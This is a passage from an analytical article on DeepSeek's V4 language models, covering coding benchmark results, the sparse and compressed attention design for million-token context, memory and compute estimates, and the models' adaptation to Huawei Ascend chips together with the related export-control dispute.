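Two other results are more favorable to V4-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* puts the preview at 31 on the firm's general intelligence index and Sonnet 4.6 at 30, though the index covers much besides code. In *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), which tests answering questions about a body of code, V4-Pro scored 0.892 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.891. However, that paper lists its model as "deepseek-v4-0324" with a window of 128,000 tokens. V4-Pro came out a month after 24 March and has a window of a million tokens, so it is not certain which model the researchers used.

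### The official V4-Pro

DeepSeek's figures for the official version of August are far better. NVIDIA reproduces them in its catalogue.

| Test | V4-Pro preview | Official V4-Flash | Official V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSWE | 12.8 | 54.4 | 62.7 | 67.5 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| NL2Repo | 38.5 | 54.2 | 61.5 | – | 69.7 | – |
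| DSBench-FullStack | 41.8 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| DSBench-Hard | 31.1 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

Anthropic ranks the model Fable 5 above its Opus line. In NL2Repo, a model builds a whole project from a written description. The two DSBench tests are DeepSeek's own.

On DeepSWE, the official V4-Pro solved nearly five times as many tasks as the preview. V4-Flash improved even more, from 7.3 to 54.4, and DeepSeek attributed this to post-training alone. So V4 was held back in April by too little training for this work, not by its size. Datacurve published DeepSWE in May, between the two versions, which gave DeepSeek a couple of months to train on similar tasks. Doing so would be legitimate, but the possibility makes DeepSWE a less neutral test of the official version than of the preview.

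These scores also depend on the agent's harness, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. DeepSeek used its own, called DeepSeek Harness, in a minimal mode.

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, measured a much lower score of 54.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 over three full trials in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026). That is 33 points below DeepSeek's figure and well below what DeepSeek had reported for the preview. V4-Pro solved 29 per cent of the hard tasks. The harness is the most likely cause of the gap. Speed may also contribute, because Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task and Vals AI lists an average latency of 58 minutes for V4-Pro across its main index. A customer who uses V4-Pro in another agent program would probably get a result between the two companies' figures.

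Yet Vals AI also measured V4-Pro at 96.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, second among 82 models and just behind Claude Opus 5 at 97.0. Each task cost two cents with V4-Pro and $1.29 with Opus 5. Given OpenAI's warning about contamination, V4-Pro's lower ranking on another coding test, 33rd of 52, deserves more trust. Across all subjects in the Vals Index, V4-Pro started 18th and has slipped to 27th of 36 as newer models came out.

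The gap between DeepSeek's numbers and everyone else's drew comment in China on the day of the release. Miao Zheng reported on the business site Huxiu that V4-Pro did worse than V4-Flash at informal tests such as writing code to draw a pelican, and guessed that DeepSeek had put up a placeholder instead of the finished model. The pelican test is weak evidence, and the guess looks wrong because Vals AI found large improvements over the preview in fields DeepSeek had barely advertised, including a rise from 10 to 49 per cent on a test of mathematical proofs.

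DeepSeek seems to have recognised that not all customers would use its harness. It said in its announcement that it had optimised the official V4-Pro for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with "one-click setup".

### DeepSeek's coding models in late 2026

V4-Pro was DeepSeek's best coding model for only four weeks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that V4.1-Flash, released in September, scored 74.2 per cent on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, compared with 74.0 for Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that version has about as many tasks as the original, the lead over Opus 5 is less than one task. On DeepSeek's Codeforces test, V4.1-Flash reached 3471, while V4-Pro had by then improved to 3348. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly ahead of V4.1-Flash on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of security work, by 74.3 to 62.8.

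Outsiders were again more reserved. Franzen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that early independent evidence suggested good performance for the price but not a clear lead in ability.

An update on 17 October moved DeepSeek closer to the top of an outside coding leaderboard. The leaderboard is run by Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare web pages that two models have built from the same request. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (Zhidongxi), in *夯爆！DeepSeek又拿下全球第一* (2026), reported that the updated V4.1-Flash had 1,670 points two days after its release. That was the highest score of any open model, ahead of Kimi K3, and it also beat closed models including Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol led it by 12 points, which under the rating formula above means that voters would prefer GPT-6 Sol's page about 52 times in 100.

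Voters on Arena judge how a page looks and behaves, which is very different from maintaining a large codebase. Opus 5 also ran below its maximum setting, while DeepSeek's model ran at its maximum. But the voters are independent of DeepSeek, so the result is better evidence than anything DeepSeek published in April. DeepSeek's model also costs about a tenth as much to use as Kimi K3.

DeepSeek has since started offering a coding agent as well as the model that powers it. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) described an open-source program called Super-Agent, which monitors developers' group chats, detects complaints about the code and suggests fixes before anyone asks.

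## Reported to handle very long prompts

The Information also reported in its January story on V4's coding that the model had made a breakthrough in handling extremely long coding prompts. It gave no number of tokens, so nobody could have tested the claim as it stood.

Two other sources, a Digital Applied blog post in February and Chuangzhiji in April, gave the figure as a million tokens. On 20 April, CnTechPost wrote that people expected a "million-level" context window.

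As reported, V4-Pro and V4-Flash can handle very long prompts. Both came out with a context window of one million tokens, and DeepSeek made that length the default across all its official services. The official V4-Pro kept that length in August. NVIDIA lists the exact limit as 1,048,576 (2^20) tokens.

Other models already accepted as much text as V4, including the Anthropic and Google models that DeepSeek compares it with in its own tests. If V4 made a breakthrough, it was in the cost of handling that much text.

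### Why long prompts are expensive

For each token, a language model's attention layers compute a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The query represents what the token needs from the rest of the text, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. To process token $t$, a standard layer compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every token up to that point, then takes a weighted average of the values $v_s$:

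$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad a_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j)}$$

(The formula leaves out a scaling factor.) The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. A model runs many copies of this process in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the length of the text, and at a million tokens it would reach about 500 billion for each head in each layer. One more token would add another million per head in each layer. If V4-Pro worked this way, with 128 heads in each of its 61 layers, attention would take about 16 trillion operations for that one token, while all its active parameters take only 98 billion.

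Memory is the other problem. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token, and this cache grows with the text. *DeepSeek-V4* uses as its baseline a common design that stores 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. With 61 layers, a million tokens would take up 250 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a processor widely used for this work, has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so a single user's conversation of that length would need nearly two of them, in addition to the memory needed for the model itself.

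### Compressed Sparse Attention

V4 has two ways of reducing the computation and memory that long prompts need, and its layers alternate between them. About half of V4-Pro's layers use Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), which merges tokens into groups and reads only the groups that look relevant.

CSA produces one entry for every four tokens. Each entry actually draws on eight, its own four and the four before them:

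$$C_i=\sum_{j=1}^{8}S_j\odot c_j$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_8$ are the lists of numbers for the eight tokens, $S_1$ to $S_8$ are their weights, and $\odot$ again means multiplying entry by entry. The model computes the weights from the tokens, so an informative word can count for more than a comma. At each position in the list, the eight weights add to one. The overlap presumably helps with phrases that straddle two groups. V4 also uses each merged entry as both key and value, so it doesn't need to store them separately.

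A small component called the lightning indexer then scores the entries. It has its own short queries and keys, and its score for entry $s$ when the model is processing token $t$ is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h=1}^{64}w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,h}\cdot K_s\right)$$

where $K_s$ is the entry's indexer key, $q_{t,h}$ is the query of indexer head $h$, and $w_{t,h}$ sets how much that head counts for this token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a bad match in one head can't cancel a good match in another unless the weights themselves differ in sign. V4-Pro keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention on those alone. V4-Flash keeps 512.

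A million-token text has 250,000 merged entries. For each new token, each CSA layer in V4-Pro selects 1,024 of them, which represent about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the text. The layers select separately, so one can use a passage that another skips.

The indexer saves work only if it takes much less computation than the attention it replaces, so DeepSeek runs it with four-bit numbers. DeepSeek also rounds the final scores from 32 bits to 16, which doubles the speed of picking the top entries. According to DeepSeek, the indexer still finds 99.7 per cent of the right ones.

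### Heavily Compressed Attention

The other layers use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which merges tokens in much the same way, but 128 at a time and without overlap. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer.

An HCA entry compresses roughly 96 English words, about a paragraph, into the same 512 numbers that CSA uses for a few words, so it can't preserve the exact wording. But HCA uses every entry, so no passage is skipped. CSA keeps more detail but leaves out whatever the indexer ranks too low. DeepSeek doesn't state why it alternates the two, but each makes up for the other's weakness.

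A token may use only the merged groups that were complete before it, since otherwise it would have access to later text. In an HCA layer, this would hide up to 127 of the latest tokens, which usually matter most, so both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

For each new token after a million-token text, a layer of V4-Pro does the following.

| | CSA layer | HCA layer |
|---|---|---|
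| Tokens per merged entry | 4 | 128 |
| Merged entries in the cache | 250,000 | About 7,800 |
| Entries the indexer scores | 250,000 | None |
| Merged entries the layer reads | 1,024 | About 7,800 |
| Recent tokens it reads uncompressed | 128 | 128 |

Sometimes nothing in the text is relevant to a particular attention head. Under the standard formula, the head's weights must still add up to one, so it has to draw on irrelevant text. DeepSeek adds a learned term to the formula's denominator, which lets the weights add up to almost zero.

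### Training at full length

A model needs training to handle long texts well, even when it has enough compute to read them. DeepSeek began pre-training with sequences of 4,000 tokens and extended them to 16,000, then 64,000, then a million. It also looked for long documents to train on, especially scientific papers and technical reports.

An untrained indexer would pick entries more or less at random, so DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary dense attention for the first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro for longer. When the sequences reached 64,000 tokens, it briefly trained the indexer, then had the models attend only to the selected entries for the rest of the training.

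### What the design saves

DeepSeek estimated the cost of producing one token at the end of a million-token text, relative to V3.2.

| Model | Computation per token | Size of KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

V3.2 was already efficient and had its own indexer, but it lacked the merging. The comparison is a little artificial because V3.2's window was only 128,000 tokens, and the savings are smaller on shorter texts. The savings are also estimates of arithmetic and storage, and DeepSeek does not present them as measured speeds.

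The settings in *DeepSeek-V4* are enough to check the cache figure. A merged entry has 512 numbers. DeepSeek stores the 64 that carry the token's position at 16 bits each and the other 448 at eight, so an entry takes 576 bytes. In CSA layers, the indexer key adds 64 bytes. A CSA layer therefore needs 640 bytes for each of its 250,000 entries, or 160 megabytes, while an HCA layer needs 4.5 megabytes. With about 30 layers of each kind, V4-Pro's cache comes to roughly 5 gigabytes. That is 2 per cent of the 250 gigabytes the common design needs, which matches DeepSeek's claim. By DeepSeek's ratio, V3.2 would need about 50 gigabytes, so a company can fit about ten times as many very long conversations into the same memory with V4-Pro as with V3.2.

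V4-Flash has a smaller cache than V4-Pro, but the difference is less than their parameter counts would suggest, because cache size depends on the number of layers rather than parameters. V4-Flash has 43 layers and V4-Pro has 61.

Most of the attention work in a CSA layer goes into choosing what to read. Scoring 250,000 entries with 64 heads of 128 numbers each takes about 4.1 billion operations, while reading the chosen 1,024 entries and the recent tokens takes 0.3 billion. Over all the CSA layers, the indexers perform more than 120 billion operations for each new token. That is more than the calculations with V4-Pro's active parameters require, although four-bit operations take less compute. Merging makes the list of entries four times shorter, but the list and the work of scoring it still double when the text doubles.

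Outsiders who tried to run the design had trouble with the indexer. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), every public CSA program its authors knew of ran out of memory on a single H200 before selecting any entries when run with V4-Flash's dimensions on 64,000 tokens or more. This is plausible, because a program that processes a 65,536-token prompt all at once compares each token with 16,384 merged entries in 64 heads, which produces almost 69 billion scores. At two bytes each, the scores would take up nearly all of the H200's memory.

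The fault was in the available software, not in the model. *StreamIndex* avoids it by scoring the entries in batches and keeping only the best so far. But because of the fault, in May someone who downloaded V4-Flash could not count on getting the advertised window from a single processor, even if the model's weights fit on it.

### Reusing a prompt

At each step, a programming agent resends the instructions, the code and everything that has happened so far, along with a little new text. If the model couldn't reuse its earlier computation, it would have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens again just to read the result of one command.

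DeepSeek saves the merged entries on disk and loads them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. Every layer also has uncompressed entries for recent tokens. Saving such entries for the whole text would take about eight times as much space as the merged ones, but the model needs only the last 128, so DeepSeek can save them at intervals or recompute them.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that in practice DeepSeek saved them at the end of each prompt and each answer. Even then they took up nearly half of the disk cache, because many conversations consist of short turns. DeepSeek had also proposed not saving them at all, but found that recomputing them required too much processing in production. V4-Flash would have had to process about 5,500 tokens (128 for each of 43 layers) whenever a conversation resumed.

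### How well V4 uses a million tokens

DeepSeek tested V4 at its full context length on two benchmarks. In MRCR, from OpenAI, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. In CorpusQA, the model must answer questions about a large collection of documents, a task DeepSeek considers closer to real use than MRCR. The V4 scores here are for the highest reasoning setting.

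| Test at one million tokens | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 83.5 | 78.7 | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| CorpusQA | 62.0 | 60.5 | 71.7 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro beat Gemini on both tests but trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by more than nine points on each. DeepSeek ran all the models itself so that the conditions would match, and left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the queries. A company testing its own model has some room to choose favourable conditions, but the results are easier to believe because DeepSeek reported its model finishing clearly second.

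V4-Flash came within two points of V4-Pro on CorpusQA, although it has less than a fifth as many parameters and reads half as many entries in each CSA layer. DeepSeek's scores varied far more between reasoning settings than between the two models.

| Model and test | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, MRCR | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| V4-Flash, MRCR | 37.5 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
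| V4-Pro, CorpusQA | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash, CorpusQA | 15.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

Without reasoning, V4-Pro's MRCR score falls by nearly half and V4-Flash gets only 15.5 on CorpusQA, so a user who turns thinking off for a very long document gets much worse results than the headline scores suggest. One possible reason is that each reasoning token gives the indexer another chance to find the right passage, and a model that answers immediately has far fewer chances.

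Accuracy also depends on how much of the window is in use. On MRCR, DeepSeek found that V4's retrieval was "highly stable" up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length V3 could already take. V4 still works over the other seven-eighths of its window, but retrieval is visibly worse, so someone who needs every clause of a contract checked would do better to split up a very long file.

Neither benchmark measures summarizing, one of the most common reasons for giving a model a long document. When DeepSeek had people compare V4-Pro's office work with Opus 4.6's, it found V4-Pro worse at condensing long inputs into short summaries.

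Part of the improvement over V3.2 came from pre-training. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the base versions scored 40.2 for V3.2, 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. The official V4-Pro may be even better, but none of the ten benchmarks NVIDIA lists for it tests long context.

These results don't exactly test the January claim, because The Information's sources were talking about code, while MRCR and CorpusQA contain ordinary text. At roughly ten tokens a line, a million tokens would hold about 100,000 lines of code, enough for many complete projects. DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 512,000 tokens in its software repair tests, but it doesn't report how many the model used, and agents usually open only the files they need. DeepSeek showed that V4 can process very long prompts efficiently and find things in them fairly well. It is reasonable to expect the same with code, but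 DeepSeek published no score for a very long coding prompt.

### The design that replaced it

DeepSeek acknowledged in April that V4's architecture was "relatively complex" because it had kept many components that had already worked in early tests. In V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, it dropped HCA and removed the overlap between groups in CSA.

The new version, CSA2, saves memory mainly by sharing entries between layers. Of the 38 layers that use it, only four create and store entries. The others reuse those, and most also reuse an earlier layer's choice of which ones to read. Because so few layers store entries, DeepSeek had room to merge fewer tokens into each one. Three of the four layers merge tokens in pairs, and the fourth doesn't merge them. DeepSeek also stores the entries at about four bits per number instead of eight.

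According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the cache now takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, so the cache for a million tokens takes less than a gigabyte.

DeepSeek also limited how much the indexer's computation grows with longer text. In the second half of the network, one layer scores the whole text and selects up to 16,384 promising positions, and later layers search only those. As a result, going from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

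V4.1-Flash is more efficient but does not understand long texts better than V4-Pro. Its base version scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, about the same as V4-Flash and six points below V4-Pro. The new attention may not be the cause, since V4.1-Flash has only a third as many parameters as V4-Pro. But DeepSeek warns that errors in selecting entries could still weaken the model in situations the company has not tested.

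### What DeepSeek's papers gave away

Around the start of the year, DeepSeek published two papers that gave observers better evidence about V4's design than anonymous sources did. One introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, and the other introduced a lookup memory called Engram. Liang Wenfeng co-authored both, which encouraged people to read them as previews of V4.

Hyper-connections are in V4, where they are the four running totals that each layer mixes. If $X_l$ holds the four totals before layer $l$, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the layer's own calculation, the update is

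$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,\mathcal{F}_l(A_lX_l)$$

$A_l$ blends the four totals into the layer's single input, $C_l$ distributes the layer's result among the four, and $B_l$ mixes the old totals with one another. V4 computes all three sets of mixing weights separately for each token, so different tokens can take different routes through the same layers. After DeepSeek optimised the code, the mixing added 6.7 per cent to the time taken by the main stage of a training step.

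The Information may have hinted at this feature, as Introl did. Its January story also described V4 as better at absorbing patterns throughout training without degradation. That could refer to the constraint on the mixing, but the description is too vague to match to any one feature.

The prediction about Engram was wrong. Digital Applied's February post named Engram first in its title, as if the lookup memory were the core of the new model. V4 reached a million tokens without such a memory. DeepSeek's technical report cites the Engram paper only at the end, among future plans, as an example of the "more sparse embedding modules" DeepSeek intended to explore.

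Engram gives a model a huge table of stored information about short sequences of tokens. As the model processes a text, it takes the last two, three and four tokens and uses a fixed formula to convert each sequence into table row numbers. It then fetches those rows and adds their contents to its calculation. A gate can reduce their contribution when it doesn't suit the context. The model can therefore recognise a familiar name or set phrase with a lookup instead of several layers of arithmetic, and a larger table needs hardly any more computation. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows ahead of time from ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on an AI processor.

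DeepSeek built Engram into V4.1-Flash, less than five months after the V4 preview. The model looks up sequences at two points in the network. Each point has eight tables for each of the three sequence lengths, so two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others. Each of the 48 tables has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, which accounts for the 196 billion parameters of separate memory.

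It is hard to tell how much the memory helps. The base version of V4.1-Flash scored 42.3 on SimpleQA-Verified, about halfway between the scores of V4-Flash and V4-Pro, which have no lookup memory. Its lead over V4-Flash may not come from the memory, because V4.1-Flash is nearly twice as large even without it and DeepSeek trained it on more data.

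## Reported to be optimised for Chinese chips

Before the launch, Reuters reported that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers had received V4 several weeks early. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tuned it for Huawei's and Cambricon's chips, and The Information reported that it would run on Huawei's latest chips. These claims are about running the finished model. A US official had already made a separate allegation about which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

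### The head start

AI developers usually show a major model to Nvidia and AMD before releasing it, so that it runs well on their chips at launch. DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), DeepSeek broke with the usual practice for V4, and Reuters could not determine why.

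Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the move was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. Bajarin expected little harm to Nvidia and AMD, because most businesses don't run DeepSeek's models and because AI coding tools have cut the time needed to tune software for a chip "from months to weeks".

Huawei may simply have needed the extra weeks more than Nvidia did, because DeepSeek's engineers write excellent code for Nvidia's chips themselves.

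### Training a model and running it

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, means passing tokens through parameters that no longer change. In training, the computer must also work out how each parameter contributed to the error and then adjust it. That takes about three times as much computation per token, or six operations for each active parameter instead of two. By this rule of thumb, which leaves out attention, pre-training V4-Pro took about

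$$6\times(49\times10^{9})\times(33\times10^{12})\approx 9.7\times10^{24}\ \text{operations.}$$

V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴.

Training also needs more memory than running a model. The 32-bit copy of V4-Pro's experts that DeepSeek kept during post-training takes about 6.2 terabytes, while the four-bit version that customers run takes 0.8 terabytes. The chips in a training run also have to work in step, so one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. A company that only runs a model can divide its users among many small groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects only that group's users.

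A chip can therefore be good enough to run V4 without being a practical choice for training it.

### What adapting a model involves

Low-level programs called kernels carry out V4's calculations by controlling how a chip fetches numbers from memory, multiplies them and stores the results. Kernels depend on the particular chip, although V4's design does not. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and can draw on libraries that engineers have refined for years. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN.

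A CUDA kernel won't run on an Ascend chip, and translating it line by line usually gives poor results because the hardware divides the work differently. Ascend chips do matrix multiplication and simpler arithmetic in separate units, and a good kernel keeps both busy. According to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, developers had for years tuned the software for running most large models around CUDA, which left Huawei's side to do the slow work of adapting it.

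V4 added to that work because much of its design was new. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model would have run as hundreds of small operations without special kernels. DeepSeek combined most of these operations into larger kernels, which it wrote in a programming language called TileLang.

The stockbroking analyst Wang (2026), in *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义*, saw TileLang as the key to V4's independence from CUDA. Wang says that a team at Peking University developed the language, and that the same code can be compiled for Nvidia or Huawei chips without rewriting its core. That may be true, but DeepSeek does not mention Huawei when it discusses TileLang. It says it chose the language mainly because engineers could write fast kernels with little effort. DeepSeek also checked its TileLang kernels against handwritten CUDA ones and, where necessary, made the results identical to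 the last bit. (Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can slightly change the result.)

V4's four-bit experts use a number format called MXFP4, which Wang lists among those that Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips support. For two other types of Huawei server, vLLM's guide to running V4-Pro on Ascend uses a specially converted version of the model. The guide calls for either two Atlas 800 A3 servers (16 processors) or four Atlas 800 A2 servers (32 processors), with about two terabytes of memory in total either way. vLLM's setup for Nvidia uses eight processors.

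### The routine DeepSeek tested on both

DeepSeek's technical report describes an important routine that the company tested on both Nvidia and Ascend processors. The routine addresses the idle time that can arise when a model's experts are spread over many chips. In every layer, each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Those chips do two rounds of matrix multiplication and send the results back. If each stage waits for the previous one to finish, the processors sit idle while data travels.

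DeepSeek's solution is to split the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and return the results of the previous one. If the connections between chips are fast enough, these transfers don't slow the calculation.

The required speed follows from the size of an expert. If a token's list has $h$ numbers and the expert's inner lists have $d$, the three matrices need $6hd$ operations. The token travels out at one byte per number and comes back at two, which makes $3h$ bytes. For a chip that performs $C$ operations a second and has a connection carrying $B$ bytes a second, the transfers stay hidden if

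$$\frac{C}{B}\le\frac{6hd}{3h}=2d.$$

In V4-Pro, $d$ is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need a connection of about 163 gigabytes a second, and a faster one would bring little benefit. V4-Flash has smaller experts and needs connections 1.5 times as fast for the same computing power. Wang describes the links between chips as a common weakness of Chinese hardware, so a method that tolerates slower links should be especially useful on Chinese chips.

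DeepSeek reports that the routine ran general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that don't merge the stages, and up to 1.96 times as fast for work where quick responses matter most. It doesn't break these figures down by make of chip, so they don't show how V4 on Ascend compares with V4 on Nvidia.

DeepSeek published the CUDA version of this routine as MegaMoE, so at launch anyone with suitable Nvidia chips could download DeepSeek's own tuned code. DeepSeek announced no equivalent for Ascend in the report. This suggests that the company was not trying to put Nvidia's customers at a disadvantage.

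### Support on launch day

Huawei announced on 24 April that V4 could run across its full line of high-performance Ascend systems. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* quotes Huawei crediting "close technical collaboration" with DeepSeek. Huawei could hardly have adapted such a complex model to a whole product line in a day, so the announcement is good evidence for Reuters' claim that Huawei had early access. It doesn't show how many weeks Huawei had, or that Nvidia had no early access.

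The Information was right about Huawei's latest chips too, since the systems that Huawei named included those built on the Ascend 950.

There is less evidence about Cambricon. The brokerage 国信证券 (2026), or Guosen Securities, wrote three days after the launch that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Chinese chips including Cambricon's. But DeepSeek names only Nvidia and Huawei when it describes testing the expert routine. It has said much less about Cambricon, though the Financial Times' sources may well have been right about it.

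"Optimised for Chinese chips" is accurate in the sense that DeepSeek and Huawei did serious work to make V4 run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. V4 does not run better on Chinese chips than on Nvidia's, though, and it is not limited to them, since Nvidia itself offers V4-Pro to developers.

### The dispute over training

On 23 February, two days before Reuters' story about early access, a senior Trump administration official told the agency that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. These were Nvidia's most advanced, and US export controls barred their shipment to China. In Arab News's version of the story, the official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

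Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised US policy without issuing a denial, saying that Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines" and politicising trade and technology.

The Information gave a more detailed account, citing six people familiar with the matter. They said DeepSeek was developing its next major model, presumably V4, with several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to them, the smugglers sent the chips to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the parts into China. Six sources is a lot for a story like this, but the US official didn't reveal where the government's information came from, so the two accounts may not be independent.

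The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips and would publicly claim to have trained V4 on Huawei chips. This prediction makes the allegation hard to test, because DeepSeek would seem to confirm it either by staying silent or by claiming to have used Huawei chips.

On launch day, Gordon wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek "said it used" Ascend processors to train V4, but Gizchina wrote that the company had not disclosed its training hardware and called the omission deliberate.

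DeepSeek's documents support Gizchina's account. The technical report's section on training set-ups gives the learning rates, batch sizes and number of tokens, but doesn't name a chip. The passage about Ascend covers only the test of the expert routine, and the speeds it gives are for inference. The entry for required hardware in DeepSeek's Chinese model card is about running the model and refers readers to Hugging Face. DeepSeek's Chinese launch material did mention the Ascend 950, but according to Guosen this was to say that V4-Pro's price could fall once the new systems shipped in quantity.

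Gordon probably attributed a statement by Huawei to DeepSeek. Reuters first reported, in a story carried by The Standard, that DeepSeek had not disclosed its processors. A later version, *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (Reuters, 2026), dropped that line and added that Huawei said its chips had been used for some of V4's training. One copy of the later version is timestamped less than two hours before Gordon's article, so Huawei's claim was already in circulation. The Daily Star, citing Reuters, narrowed the claim to part of V4-Flash's training.

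The official's prediction was only half right, since the public claim about Huawei's chips came from Huawei. Huawei has an obvious interest in making that claim, and "part of" could mean most of the pre-training or a short experiment at the end. Wang called V4-Flash the first general-purpose model whose makers had openly said they trained it on Chinese hardware, but the supporting chart cites an online AI forum as its source, and DeepSeek's documents contain no such statement.

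By the estimate above, V4-Flash accounts for about a fifth of the computation used to pre-train the two models. Even if Huawei's claim means that Ascend chips did all of that fifth, other chips would have done the remaining four-fifths, unless Huawei's chips also helped to train V4-Pro. Quartz (2026) noted at the launch that nobody outside the companies knew how the training was split.

DeepSeek most likely trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion and the reports that an attempt to move training to Huawei's Ascend chips had delayed the model. It is less clear that the Nvidia chips were Blackwells. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they were under an export ban.

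Some later evidence shows that Ascend chips can handle at least part of the training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a research group that included Huawei said it had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all of the model's parameters. *SLAI T-Rex*, a paper from July, appears to describe the same project. But the group's success is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original, because the group started with a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained and so skipped the longest and most expensive stage.

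### Huawei's chips in DeepSeek's service

When V4 came out, Huawei had only just begun mass-producing the Ascend 950PR, the version of the 950 planned for 2026. According to the Reuters story *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*, Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 units that year, with full-scale shipments starting in the second half. Reuters expected supply to fall short of demand because US restrictions keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China.

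The official release did not bring the cheaper V4-Pro that DeepSeek had linked to these chips. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that prices instead rose in August, by as much as 1,100 per cent. The largest rise was for text the system has already processed and saved, which went from 0.025 yuan per million tokens to 0.3 yuan at busy times of day. Compared with the launch prices that Guosen lists, new input at busy times was a quarter cheaper, at 9 yuan instead of 12, while output was an eighth more expensive, at 27 yuan instead of 24. Charging more at busy times suggests that DeepSeek was still short of computing power.

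DeepSeek also began to share its code for Huawei's Ascend chips. It released some Ascend components at the end of September. On 20 October, it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December, it added the code it uses in production to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips.

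The company said Ascend 950 systems were already handling a large volume of real requests for the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and half got the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, a second.

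The first of those speeds is less remarkable than it looks. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that 97.2 per cent of the input tokens were already in DeepSeek's cache. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 tokens of an average request from scratch. That much caching is normal for coding agents, but someone who submitted a new 98,000-token document would wait longer.

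DeepSeek also said that each Ascend card earned 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices, according to National Business Daily. That figure is revenue before the cost of the cards and electricity, so it can't be used to tell whether Huawei's chips are cheaper to use than Nvidia's. DeepSeek described its speed and economy on Ascend as among the best in the world, but the press reports of its announcement give no comparable Nvidia figures.

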